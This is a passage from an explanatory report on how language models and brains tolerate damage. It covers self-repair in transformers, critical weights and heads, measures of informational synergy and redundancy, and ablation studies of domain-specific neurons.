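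A layer can therefore raise a word's score directly, by adding to the total, or indirectly, through later layers that use its output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues compared these two effects in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 7B and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They first measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred answer. Then they replaced the layer's output with what it had produced for other prompts, let all later layers recompute, and measured how far the score fell.

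In most layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. They had expected it to be at least as large, because later layers would also lose information they depended on. In one example, after they disabled attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the same answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

They also found that some late MLPs normally lower the preferred answer's score, and lower it less when an earlier attention layer is missing. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Chinchilla 7B showed this repair even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that a model learns to do without them. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused such repair, but something else must have caused it here.

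### Repair without a spare part

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and tested several models on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the difference between a head's direct contribution to a word's score and the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. They found repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

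Part of the repair came from rescaling. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose a word has a score of 15, one head directly contributes 0.5 of it, and removing that head shrinks the divisor by 2%. The remaining 14.5 grows to about 14.8, so the word loses only about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they considered the figure rough.

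Another part came from neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head has added. If a head adds 10 points to a word's score and the neurons subtract 7 in response, the net gain is 3. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3 points instead of 10.

The pairwise test can be misleading in this case. Removing the head lowers the score by 3 points, removing the neurons raises it by 7, and removing both lowers it by 3, so the result is 3 − 3 + 7, or +7. Backups also give a positive result, but these neurons hold the score down and cannot do the head's job. A researcher can distinguish them from backups by removing only the neurons, which raises the score.

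Rushing and Nanda also found signs of real backup. GPT-2's backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text, and they did so on this kind too when given the input that the name movers normally receive. The backup heads are therefore closer to degenerate parts than to identical copies. Rushing and Nanda suggested that many heads can do the same job, and that later heads do it only if earlier ones have not.

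They had the impression that induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text, had no such backup. But *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) later reported redundancy around these heads too, visible only when the experiment removed a larger group.

### Backups or released brakes

Parts often oppose each other even in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total. In five of seven model families, a layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average similarity was about −0.2, on a scale from −1 for exactly opposite to 1 for the same direction. The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed during it. Removing a layer in such a model therefore also removes what the next layer would have corrected.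 However, this cannot explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 lacks the pattern and still has backup name movers.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair is a response that was already active before the damage. Removing a part completely cannot show whether another part switches on after the loss or had been responding in proportion all along. They therefore weakened a signal step by step in four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength λ of the signal in these core neurons from 1 (the intact model) through 0 (no information) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer).

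Within this range, the contribution of most other units they examined followed a straight line:

contribution = a + γλ

With a = 1 and γ = −3, for example, a unit contributes −2 in the intact model, −0.5 when the signal is at half strength and +1 when the signal is gone. A unit that switched on only after a serious loss would stay at −2 until then and rise afterwards. Of the 81 units the core neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the core. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the experiment could reach fitted a straight line of this kind, and all seven moved in the opposite direction to the signal.

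This result is limited to simple tasks with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the units in the true-or-false task because they promoted or suppressed words related to truth, so the proportion of opposing units may differ elsewhere. Still, their account is compatible with much of what Gong and colleagues found. The backup heads that Gong and colleagues describe as dormant already contributed 0.57 before any damage, and their contribution grew as more name movers were removed. The unit in the example above opposes the answer at first, then stops opposing it and finally supports it, acting as a backup.

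Such reserves can run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information in the language model Pythia-410M. As the removals continued, the backup response grew and the opposition from other heads weakened. By the tenth removal, those heads had almost no opposition left to withdraw, so any further repair would have had to come from elsewhere.

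### Removing whole layers

Work from 2024 suggests that language models tolerate much larger losses. Gromov and colleagues found that models could still answer multiple-choice questions well without many of their deeper layers, and Lad and colleagues found that models often kept working when two neighbouring layers swapped places. The running total helps explain this, because removing a layer leaves earlier layers' contributions in place for later layers to use.

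Later experiments showed that this robustness depends heavily on the task. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing even one layer could sharply reduce a model's scores in mathematics and programming, while its summaries of news articles remained about as good. The location of the most harmful removals varied by model family. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) likewise found that models shortened by existing methods lost the most performance on questions that require reasoning.

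Multiple-choice tests may not use the layers that matter for longer work. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that early layers matter most for retrieving information and for judging which text is likely, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and for writing answers. Long answers also suffer more from slight damage because one failed step can spoil the whole answer, as in the five-step tasks described earlier.

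### Tiny parts that everything needs

Some parts have no backup, and they can be extremely small. A language model contains billions of weights, numbers that set the strengths of its connections. Yu and colleagues had identified a few "super weights" whose loss is disastrous. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the experiment in five models, and performance collapsed in all of them when these weights were set to zero. Other large weights did not have this effect, so size alone was not enough to identify a critical weight.

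Whole subnetworks can also be critical. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Su and colleagues reported in 2025 that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B produced repetitive, uninformative text after losing three of its 6,144 experts. They called these critical experts "super experts".

The pairwise test gives a negative result for a super weight, but the dependence runs mostly one way. Suppose removing the super weight lowers the score by 100 points, removing some other part lowers it by 10, and removing both lowers it by 100. The combined loss is 10 points less than the sum of the separate losses, so the result is −10. The other part needs the super weight, which works well enough without it. Burroughs's engineers rejected a master computer for the D825 because the rest of the system would have depended on it in the same way.

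### Random and targeted damage

A system can survive a lot of random damage and still fail after one well-chosen removal. If someone deletes a random 1% of a model's weights, any particular super weight has a 99% chance of surviving, but someone who knows where it is can wreck the model by changing that one number. An average over many random deletions would hide this weakness almost completely.

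Attention heads differ less extremely. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews a 2019 experiment in which Voita and colleagues removed each of 48 heads from a translation model, one at a time. Translation quality fell substantially for 17 heads, about a third of them, moderately for 13 and hardly at all for 18. Voita and colleagues also found that a translation model could keep 92% of its performance with only 17% of its heads. But the 18 heads that made little difference individually may include backups for one another, so removing all of them could still do serious harm.

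### Simulated attacks on brain networks

Researchers can simulate brain damage by deleting regions from a map of the brain's connections. Santarnecchi and colleagues did this in 2015 with maps of 102 healthy people, based on which regions' activity rose and fell together at rest. *Brain resilience across the general cognitive ability distribution* (Santonja, Martínez and colleagues, 2021) reports that the earlier study found a strong correlation between cognitive ability and resilience, 0.65 when the simulation removed the most important regions first and 0.45 when it removed regions at random.

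Santonja and colleagues applied the same idea to maps of the physical connections between 82 brain regions, estimated from the movement of water in white matter. They compared 58 members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, with 129 people of average ability. The groups differed by the equivalent of 33 IQ points on a test of fluid reasoning. In a targeted attack, the researchers repeatedly deleted from the map the region that lay on the largest share of shortest routes between other regions. In a random attack, they deleted regions in random order and averaged the results of 100 runs.

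Both groups' networks broke into disconnected pieces at about the same point, after 38 or 39 targeted deletions or 51 or 52 random ones. Before that point, the high-ability group had more efficient networks, meaning shorter routes between regions. Its lead in efficiency across the whole network grew from 0.46 to 0.89 standard deviations under targeted deletion but did not grow under random deletion.

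The relation to individual test scores was much weaker than in the 2015 study. People with higher scores lost somewhat less efficiency under targeted attack, with correlations of −0.20 and −0.25 for two measures of efficiency, but the correlations were close to zero under random attack. Differences between scanners may also have contributed, because all the high-ability participants were scanned in Madrid, while 120 of the 129 others came from an American database. Santonja and colleagues found that the same regions were central in both sets of scans, but the two sets could still differ in overall efficiency.

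Deleting a region from such a map is very different from damaging one in a real brain. The map records which regions connect but not what they do, so the simulation treats two equally connected regions alike even if one handles vision and the other speech. The remaining regions also never change their activity or take over lost work, so self-repair cannot occur. A real stroke follows the blood supply and can cut fibres that only pass through the damaged area. Most importantly, the reasoning scores came from people with intact brains, and the high scorers may have done well because their networks were more efficient to begin with.

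## Measuring synergy and redundancy as information

In the 2015 simulation, two brain regions counted as connected if their activity rose and fell together at rest. Such a correlation means that the regions carry similar information, but it doesn't show whether they also carry information together that neither carries alone. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, can distinguish these cases without removing anything from the system. Several researchers have used it to argue that human brains and language models both contain a synergistic core that supports complex thought and is especially vulnerable to damage. They measure informational synergy, a statistical property of signals, so a further argument is needed to connect it to what happens when part of the system is lost.

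### Dividing the information in two sources

Information is measured in bits. The result of an unseen fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, which looking at the coin removes. The mutual information I(T; S) between a target T and a source S is the average number of bits by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about T.

When there are two sources, some of what they reveal may overlap. In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed dividing the total into four parts, a method they called partial information decomposition:

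I(T; S1, S2) = redundant + unique1 + unique2 + synergistic

Either source alone provides the redundant part. Only S1 provides unique1, and only S2 provides unique2. The synergistic part is available only from both sources together. *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a pair of eyes. Information about colour is largely redundant, because closing one eye hardly affects it. Each eye has unique information about the edge of the visual field that only it can see. Information about depth that requires both eyes is synergistic.

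Two more equations describe what each source provides alone:

I(T; S1) = redundant + unique1

I(T; S2) = redundant + unique2

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and writes the result on two cards. Each card gives 1 bit about the coin, and both together still give only 1 bit, so losing one card loses no information about the result. Since none of the four parts can be negative, the redundant part must be 1 bit and the other three must be zero.

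Now suppose someone tosses two coins and the target is whether they differ (exclusive-or). One coin alone gives no information about this, because the other is equally likely to match it or not. Both together show whether they differ, so the sources provide 1 bit of synergistic information, all of which is lost if either coin is hidden.

These two cases look just like the backups and the mutual dependence in the pairwise removal test. But the equations do not always give a single answer, because there are three of them and four unknowns. Subtracting the second and third from the first gives

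synergistic − redundant = I(T; S1, S2) − I(T; S1) − I(T; S2)

The data therefore determine only the difference between synergy and redundancy. A third case illustrates the problem, in which the target is the results of two separate coin flips and each source shows one of them.

| Target | Bits from S1 | Bits from S2 | Bits from both | Synergistic minus redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin, copied onto two cards | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
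| Whether two coins differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| The results of two coins | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The equations allow more than one solution for the last row. The natural one gives each source 1 bit of unique information, with no redundancy or synergy, but 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, with no unique information, also satisfies them. A researcher therefore has to choose a definition of redundancy before calculating the answer.

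One common definition, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide alone. For the two separate coins it gives 1 bit of redundancy, and hence 1 bit of synergy, even though the coins are independent. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge that this definition can give nonzero redundancy for uncorrelated sources, and they treat it as an upper bound on redundancy. Because the difference between synergy and redundancy is fixed, the definition also gives an upper bound on synergy. Theorists have proposed many alternatives, but some of the properties they want from a definition are incompatible, and Riedl and Rosas think no single definition is best for every purpose.

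The choice of definition matters less when the signals follow a bell curve, because most definitions then agree with minimum mutual information. Luppi and colleagues used that measure because they consider a bell curve a good description of brain scans. Their results held when they repeated the analysis with each signal reduced to "high" or "low".

### Signals over time

A brain region has no single target, so researchers often use the future of the signals instead. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues developed integrated information decomposition, which takes the present states of two signals as the sources and their later states as the targets. At each time, information can be redundant, unique to one signal, unique to the other or synergistic, which makes 16 combinations of present and later forms. The data give only 15 equations for these 16 unknowns, so the researcher again has to define redundancy.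 The studies of brains and language models described below use only two of the 16 quantities, the redundant information that stays redundant and the synergistic information that stays synergistic.

Suppose two lamps are always on or off together and usually stay as they are. Seeing either lamp is enough to predict what both will do next, so the lamps have persistent redundancy. Now suppose each lamp switches on and off at random, but the two either always match or always differ. Seeing one lamp doesn't help you predict what comes next, but seeing both lets you predict whether they will match, so they have persistent synergy.

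The number of quantities grows so fast as sources are added that Riedl and Rosas call the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources. Researchers therefore usually examine many parts two at a time, which can miss synergy among larger groups. For example, if the target is whether three coin flips produced an odd number of heads, any two of the flips give no information about it, but all three determine it.

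### Sensory and association regions of the brain

Luppi and colleagues applied the method to brain scans of 100 resting adults. The scans tracked changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells, in 232 brain regions. For each of the 26,796 pairs of regions, the researchers calculated persistent redundancy and persistent synergy.

They then added up each region's synergy with all the others and ranked the regions from lowest to highest. They did the same for redundancy and subtracted each region's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. A region ranked 200th for synergy and 50th for redundancy would score +150.

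Redundancy was relatively strong in regions that handle touch and movement and in most visual regions. Synergy was relatively strong in association cortex, which combines information from several senses and from memory, and includes frontal and parietal regions involved in controlling thought. Luppi and colleagues compared this map with the results of thousands of published brain-imaging studies and found that the redundant end matched hearing, vision and motion, while the synergistic end matched social cognition, memory and cognitive control.

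Redundant interactions were strongest within groups of related brain regions and between regions with a direct anatomical connection. Synergistic interactions were stronger between groups and between regions without a direct connection. Luppi and colleagues suggest that the brain sends vital sensory and motor signals through robust channels and combines them elsewhere. Ordinary correlation resembled redundancy much more than synergy, so a map built from correlations, like the one in the 2015 simulation, mostly omits synergy.

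Comparisons with other primates fitted the idea that synergy supports distinctively human abilities. Synergy made up a smaller share of the total information flow in ten awake macaques than in humans, while redundancy made up the same share. The macaque prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, leaned towards redundancy, whereas the human prefrontal cortex was among the regions that leaned most towards synergy. Luppi and colleagues had only anatomical scans for chimpanzees, so they compared the relative sizes of brain regions. Regions that are relatively larger in humans than in chimpanzees tended to rank high for synergy in the human scans.

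The macaque comparison held up under several alternative analyses, but the human scanner took an image every 0.72 seconds and the macaque scanner every 2.6 seconds. That difference could matter for a measure of how well present brain activity predicts future activity. A more basic limit is that the study did not test problem solving or the effects of losing a brain region. The link with reasoning is inferred from matching brain maps, and the link with robustness from the meaning of redundancy.

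### A similar core in language models

In January 2026 Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, including Luppi, Mediano and Rosas, applied the same method to language models, whose parts are much easier to remove. They studied attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model. The models answered 60 prompts, which ranged from correcting grammar to inventing a sport for Mars.

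At each step of an answer, a head produces a long list of numbers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reduced this list to its size, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. If a head's output were the two numbers 3 and 4, its size would be 5. An output of −3 and −4 would also have size 5, but it would push the model in the opposite direction. The signal therefore shows how strongly a head is acting but not the content of its output, a simplification the team acknowledged. Strength can also be a poor guide to importance. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a paper on why models flatter their users, reports a head whose influence became clear only when it was removed. None of six measurements, including the size of its output, had marked it as unusual.

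The team calculated persistent synergy and redundancy for pairs of heads or experts, then ranked each unit the way Luppi and colleagues had ranked brain regions. Units in the middle layers tended towards synergy, while those in the early and late layers tended towards redundancy. The team compared the early layers to the brain's sensory regions, the middle layers to association cortex and the late layers to motor regions. Models with random connection strengths did not show this pattern. An analysis of Pythia-1B, a small model whose developers saved copies at many stages of training, suggested that the pattern forms as the model learns.

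To find out whether these units mattered, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads one at a time, either starting with the most synergistic or in random order. After each removal, they measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word had changed. The probabilities changed more when the most synergistic heads were removed first. This measure works for prompts with no correct answer, but it counts any change as an effect, including a switch to an equally good word. The team also gave the damaged model the words the intact model had written so far, so an early mistake could not spoil the rest of an answer, as it might in normal use. Tests of mathematical reasoning can separate harmful changes from harmless ones because their answers can be wrong, and removing synergistic heads did disproportionate harm on those tests too.

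The team also tested which parts of a model gain most from training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, a set of competition math problems, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They updated only the synergistic core in five runs, only the redundant core in another five, and only a random subset of the model in five more. Training the synergistic core gave the best results, with an effect size (Hedges' g) of about 1.4 over the random subset and about 5.0 over the redundant core.

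Hedges' g divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread within the groups. A modest improvement can produce a large value if repeated runs give nearly the same score. For example, if the spread were half a percentage point, an effect of 5.0 would be a gain of 2.5 points. The estimates are also imprecise because each group had only five runs. When the model instead learned by imitating worked solutions, the choice of parts made no significant difference. Even a large, reliable advantage in training would not show that other parts depend on the core, because a part can improve a lot with training without being essential to the rest.

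### A partial replication

A separate team found much the same pattern. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, while the models answered ten school mathematics problems. Synergistic heads were again concentrated away from the first and last layers, although in the smallest model they appeared nearer the beginning than the middle.

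They then removed heads from one of the Gemma models and tested it on problems of the same kind. Accuracy fell most when they removed synergistic heads first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they started with redundant heads. The drop in accuracy is better evidence than a change in word probabilities because it shows that the model did worse at a task.

The position of the core depended partly on which signals Zhang and colleagues measured. When they used only the MLPs' signals, the balance shifted gradually towards synergy with depth, without the sharp middle region they found when they included attention. The original study had not covered ordinary MLPs, although these hold a large share of a model's weights.

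Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of abstract rules in the middle layers. They showed a model patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. They trained a simple classifier on one set of words to recognise the rules from what each layer added to the running total, then tested it on the other set. It worked best on the middle layers. This result does not rely on the synergy score, so it independently supports the view that much of the processing that finds relations among words happens in these layers.

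No comparable measurements of the largest commercial models are known, and their developers generally do not let outsiders record the activity of individual heads. The pattern appears in several model families, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one design, but no one knows whether it holds in models many times larger. A larger model might, for example, have more room for backups, so losing a few heads from the core would matter less.

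### From synergy to fragility

Riedl and Rosas conclude from the removal experiments that synergistic information "collapses sharply under targeted perturbation while redundant codes degrade gracefully", but the experiments support only part of this. Suppose a model loses two points of accuracy for each synergistic head removed and one point for each redundant head removed. The loss is twice as large for synergistic heads, but in both cases it is proportional to the number of heads removed, so both are graceful by this report's definition. A collapse would require a sudden drop, for example if removing ten heads had little effect and removing an eleventh ruined the model.

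The name "synergistic core" can also suggest more synergy than there is, because the ranking is relative. Suppose three heads have synergies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and redundancies of 5, 4 and 3. The last head ranks highest for synergy and lowest for redundancy, so it counts as the most synergistic, although its redundancy is ten times its synergy. Luppi and colleagues give the same warning about their brain regions. Any system whose parts differ at all will have some that rank as most synergistic. The informative result is that these parts lie in the middle of trained models but not of random ones.

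That result complicates the removal experiments. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, whereas the random order that Zhang and colleagues used covered every layer except the first and last. Removing the synergistic heads may therefore do more damage simply because middle layers matter more, for whatever reason. Their experiments on whole layers make this plausible, since interfering with a middle layer tended to disturb later layers the most.

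A better control would remove randomly chosen heads from the same layers. If the ranking selects five heads from layer 12, the control would remove five others from that layer, and so on for each layer. If removing the synergistic heads still did more damage, their synergy scores would help predict the damage beyond what their position predicts.

The measured damage also depends on how a head is removed. Zhang and colleagues set a head's output to zero, which removes both its average contribution and the part that varies from word to word. A constant contribution carries no information, but later layers may still rely on it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports experiments that replaced a head's output with its average instead, and calls this the more conservative choice. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' tests this way would show how much of the damage comes from lost information.

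Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that other researchers had found middle layers easy to remove because simple tests may not require a model to combine much information. The core would then matter only for harder tests. This fits the earlier finding that removing a layer can harm a model's performance on mathematics far more than on summarising. But we would expect the same result if middle layers did most of the reasoning for some other reason.

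The general link between synergy and fragility has exceptions. Riedl and Rosas consider synergy fragile because it depends on several sources at once, but they also cite 2023 work by Orio, Mediano and Rosas, which found that noise can strengthen the statistical structure shared by several parts of a system.

### When parts need each other

Two signals can have synergy even if the parts producing them don't depend on each other. A hidden operator could control the two randomly flashing lamps by tossing a coin for one and then setting the other to match it or differ from it, as before. The lamps would have a full bit of persistent synergy, but if one broke, the other would keep flashing in the same way. The damage would spread only if something else used the combination, such as a door that opens whenever the lamps match, and calculating the synergy between the lamps doesn't show whether anything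 does.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A microphone and the loudspeaker it feeds carry the same signal, so a decomposition would classify their information as redundant, even though neither can replace the other and unplugging the microphone silences the loudspeaker. A head that passes on an earlier head's output could look redundant in the same way, even though it depends completely on the earlier head. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, applies separate filters for causal and informational redundancy. It calls a head causally redundant if replacing its output has a negligible effect on the layer's result, and informationally redundant if adding an image or text hardly changes the information the head carries.

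An experiment by Riedl, which Riedl and Rosas summarise, shows that synergy alone may be a poor guide to performance. Groups of ten AI agents had to propose whole numbers that added up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Groups with no further instructions showed strong synergy over time but little coordination. Across the experiment, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success. Groups did better only when they had both, with agents playing different roles while working towards the same goal.

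A task may also need two facts together without needing synergy between two parts of the model. Riedl and Rosas give the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. If a single head combined these facts and carried the answer by itself, the heads might show no synergy, even though the answer depends synergistically on both facts.

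One way to avoid these problems is to define synergy by removal from the start. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) did this for ten attention heads of GPT-2 in the task about Mary and John. It tested all 1,024 combinations of present and absent heads and measured how strongly the model preferred one name to the other. Three heads had almost no effect when removed alone but contributed noticeably in pairs. Because the score comes from changes in the model's answers, it shows which heads are needed together for the task. Calculating the statistical score for the same ten heads would show how often the two measures agree.

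The strongest synergy in this experiment was between induction heads and heads that suppress the repeated name, with a synergy score of 0.383 and a redundancy score of 0.003. Induction heads also had the strongest redundancy, 0.226, when paired with heads that detect repeated words, and that pair had no synergy. The heads that detect repeated words could thus partly replace the induction heads, while the heads that suppress the repeated name worked mainly in combination with them. A ranking that averages over all of a head's partners, as in the studies of the synergistic core, would hide this difference.

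## Specialised neurons in language models

An average over many tasks can also hide a neuron's specialisation. A neuron that contributes little overall may still be essential for arithmetic, even if it is useless for grammar. If each kind of thinking had its own neurons, a model could lose one kind and keep the others, as expected of a modular architecture. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for such neurons in six models and concluded that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning each rely largely on their own neurons.

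These four domains come from neuroscience, which links each one to a different network of brain regions. Formal reasoning includes mathematics, logic and computer code, and in people it draws on the multiple-demand network. Nobody builds such a division into an ordinary language model, so any that exists must have formed in training.

### From paired questions to a list of neurons

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks: 8 for language, 20 for formal reasoning, and 9 each for physical and social reasoning. Each task consists of minal pairs, two nearly identical questions with different answers. In a language task, "Katherine can't help" should continue with "herself", and "Thomas can't help" with "himself". In a formal reasoning task, 132 − 129 becomes 130 − 129. In a physical reasoning task, a torch shines on rough charcoal, which absorbs the light, or on a steel knife blade, which reflects it.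 In a social reasoning task, Ali wins a competition and feels joyful, or loses it and feels sad. A model gets credit for a pair only if it prefers the right answer in both versions, so guessing would score 25%.

The neurons in this study are units inside the MLPs, and the six models, which have 24 to 123 billion parameters, contain between 1.3 and 2.5 million of them each. Switching them off one at a time for every question would take far too long. Han and colleagues therefore used attribution patching, which estimates the importance of all the neurons at once:

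attribution = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes as the neuron's activity changes. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 2.0 on "The keys on the table" and 0.5 on "The key on the table", and its gradient is 0.4. Its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4, or 0.6. A neuron that distinguishes "keys" from "key" but doesn't influence the choice between "are" and "is" has a gradient of 0, so it scores 0. A neuron with an activity of 5.0 on both versions also scores 0, even if the model can't process the sentence without it.

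The result is approximate because it relies on the assumption that a neuron's effect grows linearly. Scoring neurons one at a time can also miss backups. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores across all of a task's examples and kept the top 0.1%, which was 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

### How much the lists overlap

They then measured the overlap between the lists for every pair of tasks, dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. With 2,000 neurons per list, that is about 460 shared neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains.

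Most of the neurons on a task's list are therefore missing from the list of another task in the same domain, so "module" is a rather strong word. Tasks in different domains also share more neurons than expected by chance, since two lists of 2,000 drawn at random from 2 million neurons would share only about 2. Still, a clustering program that was given no information about the domains sorted the tasks into nearly the same four groups. The neurons of all four domains lay mainly in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons were also common in early layers.

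Tasks in one domain often use similar words, which might explain the neuron overlap without any specialised reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by how similar their wording was. Clusters based on the best of four wording measures scored 0.39, while those based on neuron overlap scored 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains.

They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can handle grammar but not reasoning. It got 77% of the language pairs right but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. The reasoning scores are far below chance because the model usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a question. Its neurons for language were distinct from those for reasoning, but the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were hardly distinct from each other. The questions alone therefore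 do not produce the four groups. But GPT-2 small is hundreds of times smaller than the other models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the division comes with the ability to reason or simply with size.

### What the ablations damaged

Overlap shows which neurons two tasks share, but not how disabling them affects accuracy. Han and colleagues therefore disabled the top neurons for one task and tested the model on another, for all 2,070 combinations. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

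| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The average of 25.9 is driven largely by formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore about two thirds of the same-domain combinations. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to about 19. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant.

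The size of these losses also depends on how the neurons were disabled. Han and colleagues gave them the activity they would have had on the other version of the question. When the model was working out 132 − 129, for example, the chosen neurons behaved as if the sum were 130 − 129. This removes information and also pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, they also tried replacing each neuron's activity with its average. The loss then fell from 32.9 points to 8.0 within formal reasoning, from 19.6 to 6.2 within language, from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning, and from 5.6 to 1.9 within social reasoning. Losses in other domains were 0.6 points, so the damage was still selective. But a model that loses the 0.1% of neurons most important for a physical reasoning task, without getting false information in their place, can still do other physical reasoning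 tasks almost as well as before, so much of that ability must lie in other neurons.

Swapping in activity from the other version could also make the domains look more separate than they are. If a neuron is equally active for both sums, the swap changes nothing, even if the model could not do arithmetic without that neuron. Han and colleagues also tried setting neurons to zero, which avoids this problem. Without its top language neurons, Qwen2.5-32B lost 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 on the others, so reasoning depended little on those neurons.

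Disabling more neurons was less selective. When Han and colleagues disabled the top 5% of a task's neurons in Qwen2.5-32B instead of the top 0.1%, again by swapping activity, the average loss rose from 18 to 43 points within domains and from 2 to 17 points across domains. The most important neurons are thus the most specialised, and disabling enough neurons to nearly remove a whole ability also damages the others.

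Each of the 46 tasks ends in one short answer, so the small losses in other domains could add up over a longer problem, as in the five-step tasks described earlier.

### What the language neurons do

The language tasks in the table test only narrow points of grammar and word meaning, so the results do not show that a model can reason without language. Five of the eight tasks test agreement, such as between "Katherine" and "herself" or "these" and "dishes". In the other three, the model must give the singular or plural of an invented word, choose between "any" and "some", or identify the category that sapphires belong to.

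The model has to understand ordinary English to answer most of the reasoning questions. It still answered them after its top language neurons were removed, so it had clearly not lost its comprehension. Neurons that help the model read both versions of a question equally well score near zero, so the ablation leaves them in place. The effect is closer to giving someone trouble with verb endings than to taking away their language.

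In one example, Han and colleagues set the top 5% of Qwen2.5-32B's neurons for a whole domain to zero, then asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without its language neurons, the model explained the physics correctly but made grammatical mistakes. It wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions when its physical reasoning neurons were removed instead. This is a double dissociation, in which each of two ablations damages one ability and spares the other, but the evidence here is a single answer to one question under each ablation.

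The overlap among the language tasks may also reflect mainly neurons for agreement rather than a broader language module, since five of Han and colleagues' eight tasks involve agreement. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) covers 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and reports that several kinds of agreement in English used overlapping units, while some other phenomena did not.

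A similar doubt applies to some of the reasoning tasks. In one physical task, the model reads about a person stacking a bottle and a brick, and has to say which is easier to stack in one version and which is harder in the other. The physics is the same in both, so the neurons that respond differently may be responding to the word "easier" or "harder" rather than being involved in reasoning about how bottles and bricks behave. Three of the four logic tasks have the same design, with "right" and "wrong" as the words that change.

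The choice of tasks and model parts further limits the result. Han and colleagues kept a task for a given model only if the model got at least 60% of its pairs right, so the study describes abilities that already worked well. They also acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been studied with brain scans, so the match with brain networks is partly an assumption. They did not examine attention heads, so the specialised neurons could all depend on the same heads for their input.

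### Earlier searches with different tools

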